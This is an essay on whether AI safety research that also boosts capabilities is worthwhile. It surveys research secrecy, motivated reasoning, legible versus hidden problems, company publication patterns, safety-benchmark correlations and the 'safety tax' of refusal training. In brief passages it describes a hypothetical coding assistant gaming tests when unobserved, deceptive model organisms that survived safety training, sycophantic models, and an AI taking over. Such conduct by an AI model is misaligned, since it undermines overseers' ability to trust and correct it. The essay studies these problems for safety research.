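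Suppose AGI is 27 years away, and a project completes all 900 shareable years of work but brings AGI forward by three years. Only 24 years then remain, so nobody can finish the 25-year pieces, and the alignment problem is still unsolved when AGI arrives, even though the project was a great success for safety by the usual count. The model shows what would follow if Soares were right that alignment depends on long, unbroken work while capabilities research doesn't. The commenter behind the A, B and C estimate disagreed, saying he had offered no real evidence for this.

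Soares has also argued that most research that helps people aim an AI probably also helps them make it more powerful, so a true science of AI would make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment. He counts this as one of three obstacles to alignment. The other two are that people can't easily tell real solutions from fake ones, and that theories rarely work the first time anyone has to rely on them.

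One critic of Soares replied with the example of the Wright brothers, who spent years making better gliders and solved steering with one that was good enough to practise on. They found that the published data on wings were wrong, built a wind tunnel, and tested more than two hundred wing shapes. Their 1902 glider flew over 650 feet, and by then it also had a movable rudder and full control in all three directions. The critic therefore rejected the claim, sometimes made, that safety came before capability because the brothers solved steering before they added an engine. The critic and Soares agree that control and performance come from the same knowledge. But a bad glider could kill only its pilot, while Soares expects no chance to try again after the first serious failure of a superintelligence.

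Because of this worry, MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep its research private by default and publish a result only after deciding that it was worthwhile to do so. This policy makes sense only if real insight into how minds work is likely to be useful to people building them. MIRI therefore shared this premise with researchers who see usefulness as a good sign. Those researchers would be encouraged by a capability gain to continue and publish, whereas MIRI would tell fewer people about the work.

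A softer version is to share dual-use findings only with groups that work on reducing risk. Guest and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes could organise this.

The best-known case of staying silent about a capabilities advance is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason in writing before it answers. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* reports that a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text-based game, knew the technique for a few years before it became public. Companies then trained their models to reason this way, and capabilities rose significantly. The post argues that the delay slowed progress drastically, but a commenter asked for evidence. In 2026 a researcher who had urged the open-source group EleutherAI not to publicise the technique wrote that it was unclear whether this had made any difference, and that he wasn't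 sure he would do it again.

Steiner thinks the arguments for secret research are weak, because secrets lose their value quickly and research that would be bad for others to know is mostly better left undone. Private results also get few critics and no outside users, so MIRI gave up much of the evidence that other researchers look for when judging whether safety work is real.

### Ngo's charge of motivated reasoning

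Researchers usually estimate the costs and benefits of their own projects. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* warned that most of the ways a project might advance alignment haven't happened yet, so the researcher can reach any conclusion about it and will want to conclude that the work is good.

In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Richard Ngo argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic helped to advance AI for a decade in the name of safety. He says they used arguments about marginal impact, meaning the difference one more project makes, as excuses. There are so many ways the future might have gone without a given project that a person under pressure can always pick one that makes the project look helpful. Ngo also blames the rest of the community for being too afraid of conflict to say when someone was doing this.

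One of Ngo's examples is the argument from overhangs. An overhang is unused potential, such as a stock of computing power that could support much stronger AI once somebody finds the right methods. Some researchers argued that using up this potential early would prevent a sudden jump later. Ngo objects that they applied the argument to whatever they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would keep progress slow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him that faster progress in algorithms would help relieve an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have made the overhang larger.

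Another example is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a model browse the internet and that led directly to ChatGPT. Ngo recalls that several researchers who cared about alignment joined it, partly on the argument that a model would be more honest if it could look things up.

Ngo doesn't trust himself or almost anyone else to work out whether speeding up capabilities was bad for the world, so he doesn't say that it certainly was. He objects to people who keep producing the opposite of what they say they want. He compares them to an investor who believes the market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. He would prefer researchers to choose as if many other people would make the same choice, and to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, so that others can tell when those beliefs turn out to be false.

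He had to withdraw one accusation, that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size. Commenters had replied that OpenAI held the paper back for about six months.

Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on supervising AI on tasks that are hard for people to check, gave the fullest reply. Marks accepted that if alignment researchers had made things worse, people following the same policy should stop, but objected that Ngo had listed the harms and assumed the benefits were close to zero. Marks thought things could be much worse, because today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, they write out something close to their reasoning in words people can monitor, and they are of some use on questions with no checkable answer. Marks also thought alignment progress would inevitably help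 AI companies sell their products, because many of the most visible faults in those products are alignment faults.

Ngo answered that much of this was luck, and that nobody could reliably calculate how things would have gone otherwise. Another commenter objected that the people Ngo criticises mostly agree that acceleration is bad in itself but believe other effects outweigh it, so he can't show that they reasoned badly without asking how large each effect was. The commenter also opposed Ngo's proposal to treat hard-to-check arguments about what would have happened as excuses by default, because it would rule out too many good plans.

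Marks offered a test for one kind of self-deception. If a researcher would be glad for every AI company to learn about a piece of work, they probably aren't doing it to help their own company win. But Marks admitted publishing less than before. Some of the work involves company secrets, and some makes models more valuable, so publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who want to stay ahead. Ngo thought these difficulties were closely related to the problem he was describing.

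The Prague researcher Jan Kulveit accepted much of the diagnosis but thought the remedy was too demanding. In early 2023 his group discussed giving language models a scratchpad for reasoning and software to help them act as agents. The group saw that these ideas would advance capabilities, so they wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. They got almost no credit for this, and for some years they had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit expects most people in that position to gradually come to believe whatever lets them take the better-paid work.

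Ngo's strongest point is that if researchers regularly overrate their own projects, a claimed ratio only slightly better than X should count for very little. His argument can't show that the true ratio was worse than X, and critics who want to condemn a project can choose their numbers just as freely.

### Speeding up the capabilities that alignment needs

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* warns that the field may be about to repeat its mistakes, and gives building automated alignment researchers as a leading example. In 2026 this became a separate dispute about whether safety researchers should deliberately make AI systems better at alignment work if those systems are going to do much of it.

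Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that safety researchers should make AI better at safety research, if they can do so selectively. They want AI to become able to take over this research earlier relative to the point at which it becomes seriously dangerous. Handing over the work would then be safer because the AI systems would be weaker. They accept that some general acceleration might be unavoidable. Much of the interest is in conceptual reasoning, which deals with questions, such as those in philosophy, for which nobody has an answer key.

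A hypothetical timetable shows what they hope for and what could go wrong. Suppose AI will be able to take over safety research in 24 months and will become seriously dangerous in 30, which leaves 6 months for automated safety work. A technique that helps mainly with safety research might change these dates to 18 and 29 months. The gap grows to 11 months, although the danger arrives one month sooner. But if the technique helps all research equally, the dates become 18 and 24 months, so the gap is still 6 months and the danger arrives 6 months sooner.

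Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, has suggested that AI systems with better strategic judgement might see that the race to build stronger AI is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. He warns that this depends on the systems being aligned, because a misaligned one could use the same judgement to take over.

Opponents expect the timetable to turn out badly. One of them pointed out that weak conceptual reasoning and unreliability on tasks without clear answers hold back capabilities research as well as alignment research. Improvements in one area also tend to spread to others. Training on logic puzzles has made models better at mathematics, and chain-of-thought prompting, which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, helped lead to reasoning models. Faster progress would also hurt people whose work mainly needs time, such as campaigners for a pause or engineers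 trying to make computing power traceable.

The same critic doubted that poor reasoning is what prevents people from handing alignment research over to AI. People would also need to trust the AI, and current models still flatter users and break their developers' rules. Work on those faults would be at least as useful for a handover as better reasoning, and would probably speed up capabilities less. The critic also saw an inconsistency in some of the proposals. Their supporters think a small team could improve conceptual reasoning because the companies have neglected it, but they answer concerns about acceleration by saying that the companies have already found all the easy improvements.

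Another commenter argued that such a project is worth doing only if it helps safety research in a way that ordinary progress won't soon provide. If safety researchers only want an AI that makes fewer mistakes, they could wait six months and the companies would have built one. Some tools probably meet this standard, such as software built for the particular needs of alignment researchers, though the commenter's own example was small, a bot that explains jargon on a forum.

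The critic argued that these projects take an unnecessary risk when other work looks just as promising, but didn't claim to know that the projects would do more harm than good. The critic would be persuaded by examples of someone speeding up a narrow ability in a language model with a method that was no use for anything else.

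## The view that usefulness is the wrong thing to look at

Some researchers don't want to judge safety projects by their effect on capabilities at all, because a project can improve capabilities and still be worth doing, or leave them unchanged and be worthless. Several ask instead whether companies would do the work anyway. Richard Ngo asks which failures the research is about and whether it tries to explain how models think.

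### Work that companies will pay for

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gave ten fields marks out of ten. Existential safety here means preventing AI from causing human extinction or something morally comparable. One mark was for how much new research in the field would help with this. Others were for how neglected the field was, meaning how far its technical progress fell short of what Critch thought necessary. He calls the scores entirely subjective. Six of the fields show the pattern:

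| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (teaching machines what people want) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to conditions unlike the training data | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematical theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
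| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Companies have obvious reasons to fund preference learning and robustness, the two fields with the lowest marks for helpfulness. Critch expected companies to use preference learning, of which the reward model in RLHF is an example, mainly to design products and advertisements. Companies also need robustness, because they can't sell a product that fails whenever conditions change. Critch thought most alignment research would similarly help companies release powerful systems sooner, which would leave governments less time to agree on treaties.

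Interpretability scored 8 even though Critch expected companies to want more of it. He valued it partly because research can show that a rule is practical. A company can easily claim that nobody could comply with a rule if the necessary techniques are ten years away, but that is harder to claim if they are one year away. A commenter who had worked for a medical equipment company thought that regulators often don't need new techniques. Makers of medical equipment already have to document every step of development, and a regulator can keep their products off the market. Governments could ask the same of AI companies.

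Woodside, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as TW123, makes a simpler version of the incentive argument. He suspects that people who argue over whether a project is alignment or capabilities often want to know whether its researchers deserve praise. He would ask how likely the work is to reduce existential risk, counting any harm it does by bringing dangerous AI sooner. He would then ask whether the market, the government, the public and the hope of status in Silicon Valley already encourage it enough. Work with some commercial value can pass this second test if companies would do too little of it on their own.

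By 2024 Critch was arguing that no technical field is safe regardless of who uses its results. An obedient AI will help its user build a dangerous one, and so will a truthful AI if the user asks it the right questions. He thought that alignment advances almost always bring powerful AI sooner, because companies quickly use them in products and in tools for their own developers. He didn't think this was always harmful, and he was glad that OpenAI had released GPT-4 quickly because it helped the public understand what was coming. He advised working out who will receive an idea and what they will do with it.

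This is harder than measuring a model's performance before and after. The answer also changes over time, because a neglected problem can become profitable within a few years.

### Visible and hidden problems

Suppose a company builds a house-cleaning robot that cleans well but sometimes breaks a vase and, very occasionally, injures a baby. Nobody will buy it until someone teaches it what people mean by "clean the room", which is an alignment problem. Some people find this reassuring, because it forces companies to do alignment work before they can make money. But once the problem is solved, the company has no reason to delay selling the robot, and the profits can pay for more powerful ones.

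Suppose the robot also has a dangerous fault that the company doesn't know about. The company needs two years to fix the visible fault, and researchers need five years to fix the hidden one. The company starts selling the robots once the visible fault is fixed, so they spend three years in people's homes with the hidden fault. If safety researchers help the company fix the visible fault in one year, that period grows to four years. If they work on the hidden fault instead and fix it in four years, the period shrinks to two. And if they convince the company that the hidden fault is real, it may keep the robots off the market until both faults are fixed.

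Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, makes this argument about AI in general. He calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and so are unlikely to allow deployment while it looks unsolved. A chatbot that helps terrorists build biological weapons is an example. "Illegible" problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists several that Dai has tried to bring to people's attention, including that advanced AI systems may coordinate so well that wealth and power become concentrated, and that AI may need to be good at philosophy before people can rely on it for safety research.

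Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has little value for preventing catastrophe and may do harm, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. He also warns that work on a hidden problem can become harmful once leaders notice the problem, if other problems are still hidden. Researchers should then move on, which is difficult for an organisation that has hired people and raised money for one subject.

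Dai's argument depends on leaders waiting for a solution to a problem they can see. One commenter doubted this because the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another noted that software companies have released products early since they became able to fix them over the internet. Dai replied that his argument would still apply to any problem that does hold up deployment. That seems right, but there may be few such problems.

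Critch and Paul Christiano had a similar disagreement in 2020. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so research on reliability mostly brings the release date forward. Christiano thought they weigh reliability against other qualities. To put numbers on this, suppose a system scores 70 for reliability and 60 for speed, and both scores rise by 1 point a month. A new method then adds 10 points of reliability at once:

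| Rule for release | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 80 | In 10 months, with reliability 80 | Now, with reliability 80 |
| Reliability and speed add up to 150 | In 10 months, with reliability 80 | In 5 months, with reliability 85 |

The method makes the released system no more reliable under the first rule, but under the second it gives users a more reliable, though slower, system. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he could treat it as roughly the only factor. Christiano's rule seems closer to how companies have released chatbots, many of which went on sale with well-known faults. But both rules lead to an earlier release, so even Christiano's has a downside if hidden problems remain.

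Among Dai's other critics, one thought that some problems are neglected for good reason, and that his advice might draw scarce researchers into fruitless work. Another saw little new in the argument, since effective altruists have long asked whether somebody else would do a job if they didn't. This commenter thought the real disagreement was about which problems leaders can't see. Dai has philosophical questions in mind, but many researchers who work on current models think that company leaders overlook the problems this work addresses too. If these researchers are right, they can accept Dai's argument and continue their current work.

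Dai also mentions Christiano's defence of RLHF, which is that researchers need to build the basic solution before they can make progress on harder problems. Dai would respond by looking for even more hidden problems.

### What AI companies publish

If the incentive argument is right, companies should do most of their safety research in areas that help their products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, provides some evidence. Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best, and judged what companies had to gain from each kind of work.

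| Area | Papers | Expected effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback, including RLHF | 31 | Much more helpful products |
| Mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a model's internal workings) | 19 | Indirect but possibly large |
| Robustness | 10 | Makes high-stakes uses possible |
| Safety evals | 9 | May teach developers how to improve models |
| Power-seeking (models trying to gain resources or influence) | 3 | Some methods could make models less useful |
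| Honest AI | 3 | More reliable products |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safer from the start) | 2 | Unlikely to help soon |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | None, except by allowing wider use |
| Model organisms (small models built to show a dangerous trait) | 1 | Little |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Valuable as AI agents spread |
| Control | 0 | None, except by allowing wider use |

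The six areas with a fairly clear benefit to products contain 72 of the 80 papers, and the other five contain 8. This is roughly what the incentive argument predicts, though there are exceptions. Honest AI would be very valuable to companies, yet it had only three papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that some of the work is still too theoretical to interest companies. They also think the large number of interpretability papers may be due more to Anthropic's values and history than to profit, since Anthropic wrote most of them.

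The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Delaney and colleagues already knew the paper counts when they judged the incentives. Companies also keep some work private, especially when it could help competitors or attackers. A Google DeepMind researcher said in a comment on the forum post that the mapping had missed about half of the company's interpretability papers from the period. He also thought the human feedback category was so broad that it included almost any paper that mentioned aligning a model after its initial training.

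Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to stay unattractive to companies: model organisms, the safety of interacting AI systems, and safety by design. A commenter asked why they had left out control, which had no papers and little commercial appeal. According to the mapping, control does not conflict with companies' interests, so companies might take it up if outside researchers showed it was promising. In a follow-up article, *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, Delaney and Guest called on governments and philanthropists to fill the gaps.

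A larger count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, of which 383 had a company author. It found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release.

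Strauss and colleagues found that few of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with what happens after release. Only 4% covered subjects such as misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial uses, or errors that could make a company liable. None of the papers they found on how AI influences people's behaviour dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with chatbots. The researchers think companies have reason to avoid research that could hurt sales or be used against them in court.

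But the figure was only 6% for the universities, which didn't sell chatbots, so a lack of profit can't explain all of the neglect. Another likely cause is that only the companies have records of how people use their products. Safety and reliability also made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI research (16%) than of the universities' (12%). So a researcher who wants to do neglected work can't find it just by leaving industry.

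### Worst cases and what happens inside the model

In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo raises an objection that doesn't depend on what companies want: the effects of research are hard to predict, and researchers can't agree on which effects are good. Someone who expects alignment to be very difficult will regard most existing work as useless or harmful, while someone more hopeful will welcome much of it. Scalable oversight, for example, helps people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check. It can catch a model misbehaving, but it can also produce better training data. AI models used as critics have found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

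Ngo therefore proposes judging research by what it focuses on. He wants more work on worst-case behaviour, which he compares to computer security. Every programmer could in principle write secure software, but security needs different skills and usually suffers unless some team makes it a priority. Similarly, a company that wants better average performance will be tempted to accept rare failures in exchange.

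Ngo also wants more work on cognition, or what goes on inside a model. In the mid-twentieth century, behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner held that scientists could study only what people and animals do. Cognitive psychologists later found that they couldn't explain language or complex animal behaviour without considering the mind. Ngo thinks most machine-learning researchers are still behaviourists about AI. That approach works for narrow tasks, but when a model behaves consistently across many different tasks, its behaviour is hard to predict without knowing how it thinks.

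Combining the two criteria gives a table, with a middle column for work that looks at bad cases but not the very worst:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling (building larger models) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause failures) |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science (how training algorithms work) | Scalable oversight | Control |
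| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability (finding human concepts in a model) | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Ngo calls research near the bottom right alignment research and research near the top left capabilities research, with a spectrum between them. He considers most machine-learning research neither, because it improves performance only on a narrow task.

Suppose a coding assistant sometimes cheats by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. One team trains it on more examples of honest work until it cheats less often. This is engineering for the average case, so it belongs near the top left. A second team assumes the assistant will cheat whenever it expects to get away with it, and tests which safeguards would catch it. This work belongs with control. A third team looks inside the assistant for signs that it thinks nobody is watching,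 and tries to explain how that belief leads it to cheat. This work is closest to the bottom right, and Ngo would still call it alignment research if the team's discovery also made the assistant a better programmer.

He admits that the exact placements are subjective. A later review of the post suggested changing the criteria too. A study of a model's internals can still be shallow, for example if it finds only that changing some setting improves the score. The reviewer would ask whether research explains the underlying mechanism, and whether a method still works when even one failure would be unacceptable. The reviewer also wanted research on the human side, because people are often unsure what they want from an AI.

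Ngo's criteria and the incentive argument can favour different projects. Agent foundations is in Ngo's most favoured corner, but Critch gave it only 3 for helpfulness, because people could misuse its results, and 8 for what it teaches researchers. Companies have good commercial reasons to pay for adversarial robustness, which Ngo puts in the worst-case column.

### Work without customers

Anyone who chooses a project based on these arguments may end up with work that nobody is waiting to use. Customers tell a product team when a method fails, but a team studying a problem that company leaders can't see, or a failure that rarely happens, may go years without learning whether its method works.

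Ngo concedes part of this. Rare failures are hard to study because there are few examples. Researchers can try to provoke them, but they find only those that they or the AI systems helping them are clever enough to cause. Proving safety mathematically would need major breakthroughs. His criteria also describe what researchers are trying to do, so a project can meet both and still discover nothing.

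Other researchers can provide some of the missing criticism, but they may share the same assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving its "ideological island". Such work can go on for years without a clear result. MIRI, for example, promoted agent foundations for years, then moved away from it after becoming pessimistic that it would produce significant results in time.

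Having customers wouldn't help researchers find hidden problems, because customers don't see them either. Researchers need another way to learn whether they are right.

Researchers build model organisms by deliberately giving a small model a dangerous trait, then test whether safety methods remove it. Delaney and colleagues mention an experiment in which models trained to deceive generally stayed deceptive after safety training. Such research does little for a company's products, and it could invite regulation or show that the company knew of a danger. But other researchers can check the results, which can also help company leaders see a problem they had missed. The results don't show that a more capable model would develop the same trait on its own.

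## What a capability gain, or its absence, can show

A capability gain is evidence that a safety method is real only if real methods produce gains more often than other methods. How much more often depends on the kind of method and on what "real" means.

### Working out the probabilities

Suppose researchers propose 1,000 new training methods, and 300 of them affect real systems roughly as their inventors say. Of those 300, 150 also improve a model's performance. Of the other 700, 70 improve it anyway, by luck or because almost any extra training helps a little. All figures in this calculation are illustrative.

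| | Gain | No gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on real systems | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Doesn't | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 methods that improved a model, 150 act on real systems, so a gain should raise the estimated chance that a method acts on real systems from 30% to about 68%. Of the 780 methods that produced no gain, 150 act on real systems, so the absence of a gain should lower the estimate to about 19%.

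Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of a gain if real ÷ chance of a gain if not)

The odds that a method is real safety research start at 3 to 7, or 30%. The chance of a capability gain is 0.5 if the method is real and 0.1 if it is not, so a gain multiplies the odds by 5 and makes them 15 to 7, or 68%. The chance of no gain is 0.5 if the method is real and 0.9 if it is not, so the absence of a gain lowers the odds by a little less than half. If a gain is equally likely in both cases, its presence or absence doesn't change the odds.

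Some methods target rare failures, such as a safeguard against a model that sabotages one coding task in a hundred thousand. Fixing that fault would hardly change an average score. Suppose such a method has a 0.08 probability of producing a gain if it acts on real systems and 0.05 if it doesn't. Seeing no gain then lowers the probability that it acts on real systems from 30% to about 29%. A gain would raise that probability to about 41%, but only 59 of the 1,000 methods would produce one. A reviewer who rejects such methods because they never improve a model is therefore relying on almost no evidence.

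The result changes again if "real" means that the work lowers the risk of serious harm. The pool then includes ordinary capability work presented as safety research, most of which improves models because that is its purpose. Suppose the starting figure is still 30%, and a gain has a probability of 0.5 if the work lowers risk and 0.6 if it doesn't. A gain then lowers the estimate to about 26%, and its absence raises it to about 35%.

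People can reasonably dispute the 0.6. It would be too high for a pool of projects that all began with a safety problem, and perhaps too low for everything a company lists under safety when it releases a model. If the figure were below 0.5, a gain would again be a good sign, though a weak one unless the figure were far below. So the two sides could agree about every individual project and still disagree about gains in general, because they have different pools in mind.

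These figures assume one attempt per method. If a researcher tries ten versions of a method that doesn't work, and each has an independent 10% chance of a lucky gain, the chance of at least one gain is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Ten versions of a method that works would almost certainly produce at least one gain too. If the researcher reports only the best version, a gain therefore raises the probability that the method works from 30% to about 40%, instead of to 68%.

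### Safety scores that rise with capability

One remedy is to require a better safety score as well as a capability gain. That would filter out ordinary capability work only if such work did not also raise safety scores. *Safetywashing* tested whether it does, using language models available in 2024.

The researchers first summarized each model's general capability as a single number. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. Each model's value for this combination is its capability score. For example, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56. The combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among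 the chat models.

Next, they scored the models on safety benchmarks, reversing some scales so that a higher number always meant safer, and used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' capability and safety rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings match, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 for safety, the correlation is 80%. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

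| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | −28.4% |
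| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

QuALITY is in the table because researchers use it to study scalable oversight. They also use GPQA for this, a set of hard science questions that had a correlation of 77.7%. About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations, so a company could raise its safety score on them by training a bigger model. The negative figures at the bottom are just as important, because they show that more capable models flattered users more and knew more that would help someone build a weapon.

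Two benchmarks for the same property can correlate very differently with accuracy because they use different formulas. A model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure, and likewise at other confidence levels. Suppose one model is right on 90% of questions and always says it is 90% sure, while another is right on 60% and always says 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so root mean squared calibration error, a common measure, is zero for both. The Brier score also penalises the uncertainty that remains when a model is often wrong. In its two-outcome form, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, where lower is better. On a broad exam for language models, the correlation with accuracy was 20.1% for root mean squared calibration error and 95.5% for the Brier score.

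The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model. The main limit on what the study can show about any single method is that it measures correlation across models. Suppose five models, in order of capability, score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 for truthfulness, and a new method adds 5 points to each without changing anything else. The ranking stays the same, so the correlation is still 100%, even though the method improved truthfulness with no capability gain. A high correlation is a reason to be suspicious when a company compares its new model with last year's, but it is little help in judging an experiment that holds the model fixed.

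adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, drew practical advice from these results. Researchers should leave the highly correlated problems alone, because more capable models will improve on them anyway, and work on those that will persist. A commenter objected that newer models tend to have had more safety training as well as more capability, so the two could rise together without either causing the other. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with more safety training. One of the study's researchers accepted that the correlations are not causal and depend on which models and benchmarks go into them, but still thought they were a practical way to start asking which problems will persist.

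A high correlation between safety benchmarks and capability isn't necessarily a bad sign. adamk and colleagues would like to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. If they succeeded, more capable models would be safer, and the correlations would be high for a good reason. We can't tell from the correlations alone whether this has happened or whether a benchmark only measures capability under another name.

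### Later tests of the benchmarks

Later work supports the study's first step better than it supports the idea that what remains after accounting for capability is safety. *One Capability or Many* (2026) found that a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in benchmark scores among frontier models, so one number still summarises general capability fairly well.

Safety has no similar summary. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalyzed the Safetywashing data and found that most of the benchmarks that capability had not explained were almost unrelated to one another, apart from three that all tested jailbreaks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and found that they measured three separate abilities. One was strictness about refusing requests, and models that scored well on it tended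 to do badly on a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, of 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, then checked whether those in the same group ranked models in the same order. Agreement was often weak within the safety groups. One version of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other tests of bias. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. The researchers warn that weak agreement doesn't prove a benchmark invalid, since two tests may measure different things under the same name.

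This weakens the case for asking for both a capability gain and a better safety score. A safety score that tracks capability adds little evidence beyond the capability gain, and one that doesn't may measure something narrow, such as how readily a model refuses.

Correlations also depend on which models a researcher tests. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability*, tested AI agents with R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Skill at recognising harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with a standard knowledge exam on their first nine models, but 0.16 on twenty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safe behaviour and a popular ranking of chatbots.

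### What safety training does to performance

Testing a single model before and after safety training avoids the problem of comparing different ones.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, did this with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses in one of two styles, either DirectRefusal, which gives a short, fixed piece of reasoning and then a refusal, or SafeChain, which has long reasoning written by another model. The accuracy figures below are averages over three tests of mathematics and science.

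| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Or trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much more willing to give harmful answers. DirectRefusal, a form of refusal training, almost eliminated those answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before the reasoning training. The method clearly acted on a real system, but anyone who required a capability gain would have concluded that it didn't. For refusal training, the 0.5 in the first calculation is therefore probably much too high, which makes the absence of a gain weaker evidence.

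The SafeChain paper had reported that its dataset improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three of theirs. Another model, from DeepSeek, lost much less, dropping about 1 point on a science test. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so Huang and colleagues guessed that a model loses less when it trains on text resembling its own. But the training also improved the DeepSeek model's safety less, reducing its harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

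The rewriting experiment in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* supports this guess. Training a smaller model, s1.1-7B, on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training it on examples rewritten in its own style lowered accuracy only to 48.7%, with a slightly lower safety score (96.3% instead of 99.5%). About three quarters of the loss in accuracy therefore came from how the examples were written, not from learning to refuse. On another dataset, STAR-1, rewriting recovered only about a fifth of the loss, so unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also has models generate their own safety examples and reports a good balance between safety and reasoning.

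The results of *SAVeR²* (November 2026) point the other way from Safety Tax. Its method rewards a model for recognising harmful requests in its reasoning, and tries to stop the safety training from undoing other skills. At each training step it works out two directions in which to change the model, s for safety and r for reasoning. If they conflict, it removes the part of s that works against r:

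adjusted s = s − (s·r ÷ r·r) × r

Suppose s would move the model 3 units towards safety and 2 units away from better reasoning, so that s = (3, −2) and r = (0, 1). The adjusted step is (3, 0), which keeps all the movement towards safety and cancels the movement away from better reasoning. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because steps are not infinitely small.

A 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average capability score fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The average capability score rose by 1.5 points for a smaller model and 0.5 points for a larger one. These gains are weak evidence that safety training improves capabilities. One of the five capability tests has only 30 competition problems, so one more correct answer raises the score on that test by more than 3 points. The method also trains the model on mathematics and programming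 alongside the safety examples, and without this extra practice the 7-billion-parameter model did worse on both. A fair comparison would give the original model the same practice without the safety training.

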